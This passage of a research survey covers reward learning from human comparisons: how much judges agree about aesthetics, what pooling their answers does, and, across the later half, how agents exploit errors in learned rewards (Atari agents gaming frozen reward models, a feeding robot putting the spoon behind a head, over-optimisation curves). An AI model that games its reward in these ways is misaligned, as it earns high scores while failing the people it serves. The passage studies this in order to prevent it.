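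The correction does not have to be perfect. In one test on the sandbag task, the operator moved the robot to a safe area instead of back towards the desired path. The method's success rate fell from 68 to 52 percent, while that of the closest competing method, which copies the person's actions more directly, fell from 66 to 30 percent.

The classifier was able to check whether these goals were met. People's corrections also showed some of how to do the task, such as approaching the bell from above, but the researchers judged the final policies by success rate and time, without new human ratings.

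Two newer methods apply the same kind of preference to a policy that already works. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) pairs the short sequence of actions the robot had planned with what happened after a person took over. It trains the policy to favour the second, while continuing to train it on the original demonstrations. *PreferenceFlow* (2026) leaves the original policy unchanged and uses a separate preference model, trained on interventions, to steer the policy's choice of actions while the robot runs. PreferenceFlow needs no task reward, presumably because the original policy can already do much of what OHP-RL has to learn.

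### Starting with a rough reward

A designer who has no competent policy may still know something about the goal. For example, a robot that has to open a window should first move its hand towards the handle. In Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, this knowledge becomes a rough reward, and comparisons train a network to correct it:

reward = rough reward + learned correction

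The rough reward can come from a person, a language model or demonstrations. The network takes this reward's value as an input, along with the robot's state and action. The rough reward gives the policy some direction from the start, so the judge does not have to begin by judging random movements.

On two simulated robot-arm tasks, the rough rewards alone produced at most 60 percent success, while the corrected versions produced 100 percent. The method still worked when the researchers reversed the sign of the rough reward, because the network learned that low values went with preferred behaviour. It also tolerated wrong answers better than learning from comparisons alone. When 10 percent of the answers were wrong on a button-pressing task, correcting a hand-written rough reward led to 98.8 percent success, compared with 16 percent for the baseline.

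Most of this evidence comes from a program that compared clips using a known reward. In the one test with people, five volunteers answered 400 questions about opening a window, and the corrected reward learned faster than PEBBLE. But the screen showed each clip's total reward above the video as a "soft reference", so the answers are much weaker evidence of what people would have chosen from the videos alone.

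The policies also worked on a real robot arm after training in simulation with synthetic comparisons. On the hardest task, picking up a block and moving it to a target, Cao and colleagues report 95 percent success, while PEBBLE never succeeded. These goals had known rewards, which the researchers hid from the learner, so they were not fuzzy. No new human judges evaluated the resulting behaviour. For MakeWaterfall, a designer could in principle reward the presence of a waterfall and use comparisons to teach the agent to make it beautiful, but the experiments do not test this split.

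### Turning a request into reward code

In *ROSETTA* (Srivastava, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a person watches a robot and says in ordinary words what should change, for example "Way too fast. Let's slow it down." The language model GPT-4o identifies what the request refers to and breaks the new goal into stages. Another model, o1-mini, writes several versions of a reward as code. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on each version, and the person chooses a favourite from videos of the results.

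The system starts from a simulated task with an existing reward, so the person has some working behaviour to react to. Giving feedback this way takes much less effort than answering hundreds of comparisons, and it lets people change the goal completely. One person first asked a robot to push a ball as far right as possible, then to spin it, and finally to stop pushing and twist the ball in place.

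The tests covered 116 preferences in five simulated environments. The average success rate was 87 percent, and people were more satisfied than before in 86 percent of cases. The success rate measures whether the robot achieved the goal in the generated code, so a robot can count as successful even if that code misses the point of the request.

The satisfaction figure comes from the people who made the requests, after they had picked their favourite result. They are well placed to judge whether a robot did what they wanted, but they are not independent, and choosing the best of several attempts raises the score. The comparison with two earlier code-writing systems is fairer because people chose among those systems' results in the same way. ROSETTA did better overall, but not on requests that only corrected a mistake without changing the goal.

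Some requests were for fuzzy qualities, such as smoother or less stressful movement, while others were for checkable results, such as stacking cubes in a new order. Code can reward a fuzzy quality only through something measurable. "Slow down" translates easily into a speed limit, but "make it graceful" is much harder to translate. A residual reward model could learn such a quality without anyone naming it, if its inputs contain the relevant information and there are enough comparisons.

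In a small test, Srivastava and colleagues transferred policies to a real robot arm for four pairs of successive requests about arranging cubes. The arm succeeded 72.5 percent of the time on the first requests and 80 percent on the second.

In simulation, one person asked a robot to push a ball to a place beside a bin instead of picking it up. Some of the resulting policies still picked up the ball and put it in the right place. The person preferred a policy that nudged the ball gently towards the bin but never got it there.

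## Whose taste does the learned reward represent?

ROSETTA trained each policy for the person who had asked for it, and the looping drone learned from a single annotator. Most reward models are instead trained on pooled answers from many judges, without tracking who gave which answer. The score then reflects the group's taste, and how well it suits the group's members depends on how much they agree.

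### How far do people agree about beauty?

In *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment*, Isik and Vessel (2019) showed 50 people 30-second videos of dance and of landscapes, similar to what a judge of graceful movement or scenic pictures would see. They correlated each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's in the same group, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The correlations ranged from 0.31 to 0.43 for dance and from 0.39 to 0.54 for landscapes. Earlier research using the same measure had found 0.85 for photographs of faces, 0.60 for photographs of landscapes and 0.31 for artworks.

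People watched every video twice and mostly gave similar ratings both times, so carelessness does not explain most of this disagreement. Individual taste accounted for more of the repeatable variation than shared taste did. Some viewers' enjoyment rose just as others' fell. But all the videos were artistic clips made by competent people, and viewers would presumably have agreed more if half of the dancers had performed badly.

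Other research also finds that taste in beauty is partly shared and partly individual. According to *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment*, studies commonly find that individual taste explains at least half of the variation in people's judgements, although many people like symmetry and curved contours. *Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content* reports that a model fitted to some viewers' beauty ratings of a film can predict other viewers' ratings. The predictions were worse for *Loving Vincent*, an animation made from oil paintings, than for the other film in the study.

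In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked ten professional designers to rank posters, logos and other graphics made by four image generators. Five designers judged aesthetic qualities. For comparison, the other five judged a checkable quality, how well each design followed its written description. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two people put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The last column of the table converts tau into the share of pairs on which two designers agree.

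| Quality | Kendall's tau | Agreement on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Colour harmony | 0.103 | 55% |
| Typographic craft | 0.119 | 56% |
| Mood and tone | 0.147 | 57% |
| Requested colours appear | 0.144 | 57% |
| Layout matches the description | 0.182 | 59% |
| Requested text appears correctly | 0.224 | 61% |

Random rankings would give 50 percent. Designers agreed more on checkable qualities, but by less than one might expect, and they agreed no more on whether the requested colours appeared than on mood. Agreement on overall preference was almost the same within the two groups of designers (0.159 and 0.163), so probably neither group was simply more consistent than the other. For comparison, agreement is 0.144 among people ranking kinds of sushi and 0.302 among people ranking photo-like images from the better generators.

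Designers also disagree about app screens. In *DesignPref* (2025), Peng, Bigham and Wu had 20 designers compare the same 600 pairs of screens, and two designers chose the same winner 62.4 percent of the time. Agreement was 72 percent for forms but 54 to 57 percent for login pages, camera screens and a few other types. When designers explained their choices on evenly split pairs, they often mentioned the same considerations but weighed them differently. For example, some wanted calm, sparse screens while others wanted more options in view, and some liked dark themes while others liked light ones.

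Judges agree more when the options differ more in quality. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), a dataset of judgements about generated images, shows lower agreement when the images being compared come from generators of similar quality. The same will probably happen as an agent trains. Early on, judges compare a waterfall with a puddle and nearly all give the same answer, but later they compare two good waterfalls, and their answers reflect more of their own tastes.

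A group's ranking can be stable even when individuals agree only weakly, because averaging over many judges cancels much of the individual variation. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), individual experts' rankings of aesthetic quality correlated with the group's consensus at 0.777 to 0.923 when they compared pairs, and at 0.714 to 0.870 when they scored items one at a time. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores from 10 to 81 percent, so part of the apparent disagreement came from how they used the scale. Some datasets are also designed for consensus. *HPSv3* (2025) set an agreement threshold of 0.9 for images scored by 9 to 19 experts, so its high agreement is partly a result of that threshold.

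### Do judges agree about buildings in Minecraft?

Entrants in the Generative Design in Minecraft competition, which began in 2018, write programs that build a settlement on a map the entrants have not seen. These programs place blocks directly instead of controlling a character, so they are not embodied agents, but the judges walk through the settlements as players would. The judges score adaptability to the terrain, functionality, narrative and aesthetics separately, each from 0 to 10.

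*The AI Settlement Generation Challenge in Minecraft* (Salge, Green and colleagues, 2021) reports that eight judges scored four entries in the first year. The average correlation between pairs of judges was 0.51, and seven of the eight agreed on the winner. That is good agreement, but on the scoring as a whole rather than on aesthetics. The winner led the next-best entry by 2.61 points on adaptability and by only 0.42 on aesthetics. Ranking the entries on aesthetics alone would have given the same order, though judges who admired a settlement's roads may also have scored its looks more generously.

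The aesthetics category is also less fuzzy than its name suggests. In *Impressions of the GDMC AI Settlement Generation Challenge in Minecraft* (2021), Salge, Aranha and colleagues explain that it is less about beauty than about avoiding simple design errors that are obvious to people but not to algorithms. Judges can agree on such errors even if their tastes in architecture differ.

Taste should matter more as entries improve. The winner in 2018 averaged 4.21 for aesthetics, while a later entry described in *Believable Minecraft Settlements by Means of Decentralised Iterative Planning* (2023) scored 7.08, which counts as expert human work on the competition's scale. By 2021 the organisers were unsure whether an ideal settlement would resemble what players really build, which is often chaotic, or a professional's showpiece. Some community members wanted to stop naming winners, because several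 very different settlements might be equally good.

### What pooling does to a split

Suppose 100 judges compare a tall waterfall with a wide one, and 60 prefer the tall one. The Bradley–Terry model fits these answers best when the gap between the two scores is

ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405

The gap would be the same if all 100 judges were unsure and each had a 60 percent chance of choosing the tall one. Nobody would then mind much which one the agent builds, whereas if the judges are split, 40 of them reliably want something else. An agent that maximises the score builds only tall waterfalls either way, even if the split were 51 to 49. Asking the same people again would distinguish the two cases, but only if the data recorded who gave each answer.

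Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one option to another. The 60 judges might give the tall waterfall 6 out of 10 and the wide one 5, while the other 40 give them 0 and 10. The wide waterfall would then have the higher average, 7.0 against 3.6, but the tall one would still get the higher fitted score.

With three waterfalls, a group can have circular preferences even if every member is consistent. If one third of the judges rank them A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. As with a single judge's circular preferences, no set of scores can fit these majorities, and the Bradley–Terry model gives all three waterfalls the same score. In practice, the waterfall the agent learned to build would depend on small chance variations in the sample.

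Such cycles occur in real data, though less often than they would by chance. Zhu and colleagues looked for them in the majority preferences of five designers over four images. They found a cycle for 6 to 15 percent of the design briefs, depending on which quality the designers judged, compared with 21 percent for random rankings. No individual designer's answers contained a cycle, so all the cycles came from pooling the designers' answers.

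The researchers conclude that designers share a weak common order, with individual noise on top, and that the data rule out factions with incompatible tastes. The low rate of cycles suggests some shared order, but it can't rule out every kind of faction. If three designers rank four images in one order and two rank them in the reverse order, the majority follows the three and there is no cycle. This test would therefore miss a split between designers who prefer tall waterfalls and designers who prefer wide ones.

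### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the answers but that the reward model does not receive as input, such as the judge's identity, the day of the judgment, or which of several criteria the judge had in mind. The paper proves that fitting a Bradley–Terry model to answers affected by hidden context ranks the options by their average probability of being preferred to the others, which is equivalent to a well-known voting rule called Borda count.

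The result can depend on options that nobody ranks first. Suppose 60 judges rank a tall waterfall first, a wide one second and a trickle last, while 40 rank them wide, trickle, tall. The table shows how often the option in each row wins.

| | Against tall | Against wide | Against trickle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tall | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Wide | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| Trickle | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

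If judges see only the tall waterfall and the wide one, the tall one gets the higher score. Adding the trickle to the options gives the wide one the higher score, even though 60 percent of judges still prefer the tall one to the wide one and the trickle is nobody's favourite.

The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a score for each option that can take any value. Embodied training usually breaks the second assumption, because the software picks the pairs and the policy's current behavior determines which attempts are available to compare. The result may therefore not match the Borda count exactly, but the mix of bad attempts can still influence which good attempt scores highest.

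Judges who understand this have a reason to lie. If the 60 who prefer tall waterfalls claimed to like a trickle more than a wide waterfall, the wide one's average would fall to 40 percent and the tall one would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive, which voting theorists had long known about. The incentive matters more when the judges will live with the result than when they are contractors who never see the agent again.

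The researchers prove that a reward learned from pooled comparisons ranks options by average utility if judges' departures from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every option. This roughly holds when disagreement is just noise, but fails when particular options divide people. They also prove that no method can always recover average utility from anonymous comparisons, however many it has.

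### A reward for each person or group

One remedy is to fit a separate reward to each person's answers. Peng and colleagues did this for their 20 designers, training each model on 360 of that designer's answers. The personal models correctly predicted 60.2 percent of a designer's other choices, compared with 57.5 percent for a model trained on all 20 designers' answers. The personal models therefore did better with a twentieth of the data, but only by 2.7 percentage points. Another designer picked at random agrees with a given designer 62.4 percent of the time, slightly more often than the personal model does.

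Each designer spent about 90 minutes giving the full set of 600 answers, which is a lot to ask of a casual user. An embodied agent also needs a policy that can act on each person's reward. Clark and colleagues limited the computation this required by adjusting five settings of a single walking policy, but training a new policy for every user would take much more.

Grouping people with similar tastes is a compromise. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called PREC, which first trains a network on everyone's recorded movements, without labels. It then alternates between assigning each user to the group whose reward best explains their labels and refitting each group's reward, mainly to its members' labels. Finally, it trains one policy per group. The researchers have in mind products such as powered exoskeletons, where a manufacturer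 may have to validate every policy before people can use it.

The researchers tested PREC on four simulated robots with 30 users, each of whom labelled 50 or 100 short clips as good or bad. With three or five groups, PREC achieved higher average satisfaction than either a single pooled reward or a separate reward for each user. It also did better for the least satisfied 30 percent of users. These advantages largely persisted when the researchers corrupted 16 or 28 percent of the labels. Each separate reward had too few labels to learn from, and the pooled reward had to fit conflicting ones.

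However, the users were programs that scored movement by a weighted sum of three measurable features, such as energy efficiency, posture and regularity of gait. The experiment therefore shows that PREC can recover differences of this simple kind, not that human tastes in movement fall into a few groups. PREC needs no more labels than the methods it beat (1,500 or 3,000 in total), but the data must record who gave each label, and a new user would have to label some clips before the system could assign them to a group. The company that deploys the robot chooses the number of groups, which determines how small a minority can be and still get its own policy.

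### A distribution over scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no extra labels and no record of who gave each label. Their model gives each option a range of possible scores instead of one number. One version represents this range by a mean and a spread, using the same formula as REC, the drone's training method. In REC the spread measures uncertainty that more data could reduce, while here it measures the effect of hidden context, which would remain even with unlimited data.

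The evidence comes from chatbots. Researchers mixed judgements about which answer was more helpful with judgements about which was less harmful, without labelling which was which. In one version of the model, the answers themselves explained 89 percent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77 percent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 percent for the mixture. The drop indicated that the model lacked information that affected the judgements. Using another version, the researchers ranked answers by a pessimistic score from the bottom of each answer's range. This ranked a harmful answer higher in 13 percent of test cases designed to elicit one, compared with 25 percent for an ordinary reward model.

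For waterfalls, a wide spread would show a designer that people's answers were inconsistent, but not who wanted what. It also would not distinguish a divided group from an unsure one, since the method counts both as hidden context. Someone must then decide how pessimistic to be. Pessimism makes sense for harmful answers, but for taste it favours options that few people dislike, which may be bland.

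### Separate questions and their weights

People sometimes disagree because they weigh the same qualities differently, and asking about each quality separately can reveal this. BASALT's judges answered separate questions about location and picture, and Torne and colleagues trained a robot on such answers. An overall rating can hide a quality altogether. Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025), in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, found that people's overall ratings of images closely followed their aesthetic ratings but had little to do with whether the requested objects appeared. A reward fitted only to overall ratings might therefore favour a beautiful picture of the wrong thing.

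Every extra question requires more labels. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, a designer took roughly three hours, at about $90 an hour, to make 480 comparisons for each quality. Asking separate questions also does not guarantee agreement, as the figures for colour harmony show.

Someone still has to combine the answers into one score. Suppose one waterfall scores 8 for location and 4 for its picture, and another scores 5 and 8. With equal weights the second is better, 6.5 to 6.0. If location counts double, the first is better, 6.7 to 6.0. Judges' answers about location and picture don't determine which weights are right. The designer can choose them, estimate them from overall verdicts (which brings back the pooling problem) or let each user set them. The last option seems best when the qualities have names people understand, because moving a slider is much faster than answering 600 comparisons.

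### Does optimising an average make everything look alike?

The agent in the example built only tall waterfalls because it maximised the score. An agent could use the same score and still vary what it builds, by choosing each type with a probability proportional to exp(score / T), where a higher T gives more variety. With T = 1, it would build tall waterfalls 60 percent of the time, matching the judges. With T = 0.1, it would build them 98 percent of the time. Training that pushes more strongly towards high scores similarly leaves less variety.

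Researchers have observed this loss of variety in image generators. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) traces it to reward models that score each image separately, regardless of how similar it is to the others. In its analysis, training leaves only the type of image with the highest average reward. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces a benchmark for the problem and reports that generators with high reward scores can converge on a single style or on overexposed pictures. It attributes this to biases in the reward model, so the resulting style may not be one that most people like.

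This evidence is about images, and studies of embodied agents have mostly measured success or preference rather than variety. But the same mechanism should apply to any agent whose attempts are scored one at a time. People can produce a similar effect without a learned reward. Salge and colleagues describe entrants in the Minecraft settlement competition adopting features of the previous year's winner, and some judges complained of repeatedly seeing the same buildings, including a style of high-rise introduced in 2019.

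More variety can please fewer people. If each of the 100 judges receives one waterfall, an agent that builds only tall ones pleases the 60 who prefer them. An agent that builds 60 percent tall and 40 percent wide and assigns them at random pleases 52 on average. Only an agent that knows each person's taste can please all 100. Random variety helps when the same person sees many waterfalls and would tire of one kind. To learn this preference for variety, a reward model would need judges to compare whole collections.

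## How does an agent exploit errors in the learned reward?

Even if all judges had the same taste, an agent trained on their comparisons could learn behaviour that none of them wanted. The reward model is usually accurate on clips like those the judges compared, but training moves the policy towards behaviour that those clips do not contain. Some of the new behaviour is better, and some scores well only because the reward model overrates it. Training reinforces both, because the agent receives only the score.

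An early example comes from Pong, a simple table-tennis video game. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. The researchers thought this happened because the policy meets different situations as it improves, so the reward model had learned only part of the goal from the early clips. A beginner constantly misses the ball, so the reward model probably learns from comparisons of its clips that returning the ball is good long before it learns anything about winning shots.

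The judge in this experiment was a program that knew the true reward, so every answer was correct. The failure came from answers that covered the wrong behaviour, not from human mistakes.

### Frozen reward models on Atari

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested what happens when the comparisons stop. They trained agents on nine Atari games using human demonstrations and comparisons of 1.7-second clips. A program answered most of the comparisons. The researchers then froze the reward model from the best run on each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

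The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, even though its reward model had already learned from good play, which might be expected to speed up learning. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the learned reward rose dramatically while the actual game score collapsed.

The same reward models had worked for the original agents because the models and agents were trained together. When an original agent drifted into behaviour that the model overrated, that behaviour soon appeared in the clips people compared, and their comparisons corrected the model. The frozen model received no new comparisons, so it kept overrating such behaviour when the new agent found it.

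Ibarz and colleagues trace part of the problem to timing. The learned reward matched the game score better over 1,000 steps than over 25, and an agent can exploit slightly mistimed rewards. For example, suppose the reward model gives a point when a character approaches a jewel instead of when it picks the jewel up. The total is right if the character walks up and takes the jewel, but it can also step back and forth and collect a point on each approach.

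In Seaquest, a submarine game, the agent kept shooting enemies and never learned to bring divers to the surface, which earns far more points. One reason was that each comparison recorded which clip was better but not by how much, so a 10-point clip losing to an 11-point clip was recorded the same way as it losing to a 100-point clip.

One remedy is to keep asking for comparisons throughout training. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when the reward model was frozen. With new comparisons, the game score still sometimes fell temporarily as the learned reward rose, especially when some answers were wrong. The full schedule used 6,800 comparisons, or about nine hours of one person's work at the researchers' rate of 750 an hour. At the five minutes BASALT's judges needed for each pair of waterfall attempts, the same number of comparisons would take about 570 hours.

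Fresh comparisons also correct the reward model only towards what the judges prefer. In Pong and Breakout, the human judges prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points. The agent could then benefit from dropping the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit.

Demonstrations helped in two ways. They gave the policy a competent start, and they supplied extra comparisons without a judge. The software paired clips of the early agent with clips of the demonstrator and marked the demonstrator's as better. These automatic answers raised scores in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. (NotYourRL, the BASALT team whose reward model reached 80 percent accuracy without improving its agent, had only automatic answers.)

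However, a weak demonstrator can hold the agent back. In Enduro, the agents trained on comparisons drove better than the expert, and demonstrations made them worse. In Breakout, the expert never tunnelled behind the wall, and automatically answering comparisons in the expert's favour lowered the score. Demonstrations also did not make the reward models safe to freeze, since new agents exploited frozen models from runs that had used demonstrations.

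### Right answers for the wrong reason

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) uses simulated robots to study causal confusion, the risk that a reward model relies on something that merely accompanies good behaviour. Its tasks include Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm has to touch a target, Feeding, in which a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and Itch Scratching, in which a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm.

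The researchers recorded 324 attempts by an expert policy, replacing between none and all of its actions with random ones. A program used the true reward to compare all 52,326 pairs of attempts. The researchers fitted a reward model to these comparisons, tested it on comparisons of new attempts from the same source, and then trained a policy on the model's scores.

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward |
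|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The policies trained on the learned reward scored highly on it, so reinforcement learning did not cause the failure. In Feeding, the learned reward averaged 277 for the policy trained on it and only 124 for the policy trained on the true reward.

In almost all of the recorded Feeding attempts, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so moving closer to the mouth also meant moving toward the back of the head. The reward model learned to reward this backward movement, and the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. The model correctly ranked feeding above spilling the food, but it had never compared feeding with moving the spoon behind the head.

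The Reacher arm learned to fold up and spin. In the recordings, fast joint movement was very slightly correlated with high reward, so the reward model added a small reward for speed. This hardly affected its predictions for the recorded attempts, but the trained arm spun so fast that the reward for speed outweighed the reward for reaching the target.

A reward model for waterfalls could fail in the same way. If the best waterfalls in the comparisons all happened to stand against a bright sky, the model might learn to reward the sky, and the agent could then earn a high score by looking up.

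An agent can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is correct. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes agents trained in CoinRun, a game in which the coin is always at the right end of the level. Agents can learn to run to the right instead of to the coin, even though the game rewards them for getting the coin. The error is in the policy, so checking the reward model would not reveal it.

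Tien and colleagues tried several remedies. Removing inputs unrelated to the goal, such as joint speeds, greatly improved performance on Reacher. It did not help with Feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the true reward also uses. In Itch Scratching, adding an input for whether the robot had just made a proper scratch helped a lot. But this requires a programmer to define a proper scratch, and fuzzy goals lack that kind of rule.

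Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised success in Feeding from 6 to 60 percent, but in Itch Scratching only from 0 to 1 percent. Missing information reduced success the most. In a separate Feeding experiment, success was 97 percent when the reward model had all the relevant inputs. When the researchers hid what was happening to the food, success fell to 4 percent, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth and spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 percent of the time with the same information hidden from it. The reward model therefore needs inputs that cover what the judges care about, even if the policy can succeed without them. For MakeWaterfall, this includes whether the agent built the waterfall in its picture.

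The researchers also tried fresh comparisons, which had worked on Atari. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten new attempts from the latest policy, had the program compare them with each other and with the old attempts, and continued training both networks. Afterward, the reward model still predicted comparisons very well, but the policy still performed badly. The researchers call this experiment preliminary, and it does not explain why fresh comparisons worked on Atari but not here. Correcting one false clue may simply lead the agent to exploit another.

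### Why accurate predictions do not guarantee good behaviour

A reward model's accuracy is an average over the comparisons in a test set, whereas training pushes the agent towards whatever behaviour the model scores highest.

Suppose an agent can attempt MakeWaterfall in 10,000 ways. The reward model ranks 9,999 of them perfectly but gives the top score to the worst one, a close-up of bare rock. Only one random pair in 5,000 includes the close-up, so the model is right on at least 99.98 percent of comparisons. A policy that maximises the score produces the close-up every time. Its regret (the gap between its true reward and the best possible) is as large as it can be. Low regret is guaranteed only if the reward model is accurate about everything the policy can do, including things that almost never appear in the test set.

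Experiments by Tien and colleagues show the same gap on a smaller scale. Some reward models with 99.5 percent accuracy on held-out comparisons led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5 percent accuracy that had learned from less data. The researchers also measured how far learned rewards were from the true reward, on a scale where 0 means they are equivalent. A larger network's reward was closer to the true one than a smaller network's on the recorded behaviour (0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on the behaviour that appeared during reinforcement learning (0.707 against 0.598).

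*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) likewise concludes that accuracy alone can miss the risk of over-optimisation. A more informative test would be to have judges compare clips from the current policy and check the reward model's predictions against their answers. This takes judges' time, but their answers can also be used in the next round of fitting.

### What is a high score worth?

Errors matter more at high scores even if the agent never looks for a loophole. Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of the behaviour's true quality and an error. Both follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the error does not depend on the quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for this case:

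expected quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

Behaviour that scores 3 has an expected quality of 3 × 1 / (1 + 1) = 1.5. A score of 3 is rare and usually requires both good behaviour and an error that raises the score. With a more accurate reward model, whose error has a variance of 0.25, the expected quality would be 2.4.

This is a mild problem. The agent is worse than its score suggests, but a higher score still means better behaviour, so more training still helps.

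The problem is much worse if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but far more common than in a normal distribution. The table compares normally distributed errors with errors from a standard Cauchy distribution, which is heavy-tailed. True quality is normally distributed in both cases.

| Score | Expected quality with normal errors | Expected quality with Cauchy errors |
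|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.1 |

With Cauchy errors, behaviour that scores 20 is barely better than average. An error of 20 is unusual, but a quality anywhere near 20 is practically impossible, so the score almost certainly comes from the error.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies how reward errors affect RLHF when a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. If the errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty lets the optimal policy become arbitrarily good. If they are heavy-tailed, some policies can earn an arbitrarily high learned reward while being no better than the starting policy. The reward models tested appeared light-tailed, but the paper warns that future ones may not be.

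One way to guard against large errors is to train several reward models and lower the scores on which they disagree. Suppose three models give an ordinary good picture scores of 2.5, 3 and 3.5, and a strange one 1, 2 and 9. The strange picture has the higher average, 4 against 3. Subtracting the standard deviation from each average gives 0.4 for the strange picture and 2.6 for the ordinary one, so the agent no longer gains by taking the strange one.

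*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports that earlier research found robust ensembles and cautious scoring of this kind can reduce over-optimisation, though the evidence comes mainly from language models. Christiano and colleagues averaged their three reward models' scores, while REC, the drone's training method, gave the policy a bonus where REC's networks disagreed. The bonus makes sense while a judge is still comparing behaviours, because the disputed behaviour soon appears in a comparison. If the reward model were frozen, the bonus would steer the agent towards the model's errors.

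Cautious scoring has drawbacks besides needing extra networks. It penalises anything unfamiliar, including a waterfall that is beautiful in a new way. It also fails when all the reward models make the same error. For example, if the spoon approaches from the front in every recording, several models trained on those recordings will probably all give a high score to a spoon at the back of the head.

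### Over-optimisation curves from language models

The most careful measurements of over-optimisation come from work on language models. Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with a large reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on 90 percent of the comparisons. Finally, they trained a language model on the smaller models' scores while tracking the large model's score. Using human judges for this tracking would have been very expensive.

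The true score rose, peaked and then fell, while the learned score kept going up. To describe the curves, the researchers measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies choose identically and grows as their choices differ. If d is the square root of this divergence, the true score under reinforcement learning follows

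true score = d × (α − β log d)

They also tested best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest learned score. In that case,

true score = d × (α − β d)

Here α reflects how much the policy gains at first, and β how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. Both depend on the reward model and the method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β, so an agent that goes far enough past the peak loses everything it gained. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers and then tested it on up to 60,000.

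With independent normal errors, as in the example above, the true score would never fall. Gao and colleagues conclude that their reward models must also have had other kinds of errors. Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher true scores. Equally accurate models also seemed about equally robust, though the evidence was weak. This does not contradict the results for simulated robots, because the comparisons here used answers from the policy that training started from.

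Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits language models trained directly on comparisons. The measure of true quality was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers did not fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

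Aouad and colleagues ask how far a policy can safely move given the number of comparisons behind its reward model. In their theory, the possible improvement grows roughly with

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, moving further brings no reliable gain. A thousandfold increase from 1,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons doubles log M, so it raises the possible improvement by only about 41 percent. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a large reward model, the formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the results. However, both the theory and the experiments fix the comparisons in advance. Asking judges about the policy's latest behaviour might use their answers more efficiently.

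### Staying close to the starting policy

Developers of language models commonly subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence from the starting policy. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked much like stopping training early. At a given divergence, it allowed a higher learned score but did not measurably improve the true score. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

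Tien and colleagues tried a related penalty on their simulated robots. They trained a second network to distinguish the behaviour in the comparisons from new behaviour, and lowered the reward when the robot strayed too far from the behaviour in the comparisons. The penalty didn't help at any strength they tried, and performance got even worse. They attribute this to the agent exploiting the second network as well as the reward model.

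Using the penalty also means assuming that the starting policy is worth staying close to, which is reasonable for an agent that has learned from demonstrations, such as the one in the Playhouse. But Hopper started with random movements, and a penalty strong enough to keep it near them would have prevented the backflip. Even a competent agent may have to change a lot to become graceful, and the penalty discourages those changes as much as harmful ones.

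### When the reward is an aesthetic predictor

Direct evidence about rewards for beauty comes mostly from image generators. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Black, Janner and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion, which produces images from written prompts, to raise the score of an existing aesthetic predictor. The predictor had learned from 176,000 human ratings of images from 1 to 10. The prompts named 45 common animals.

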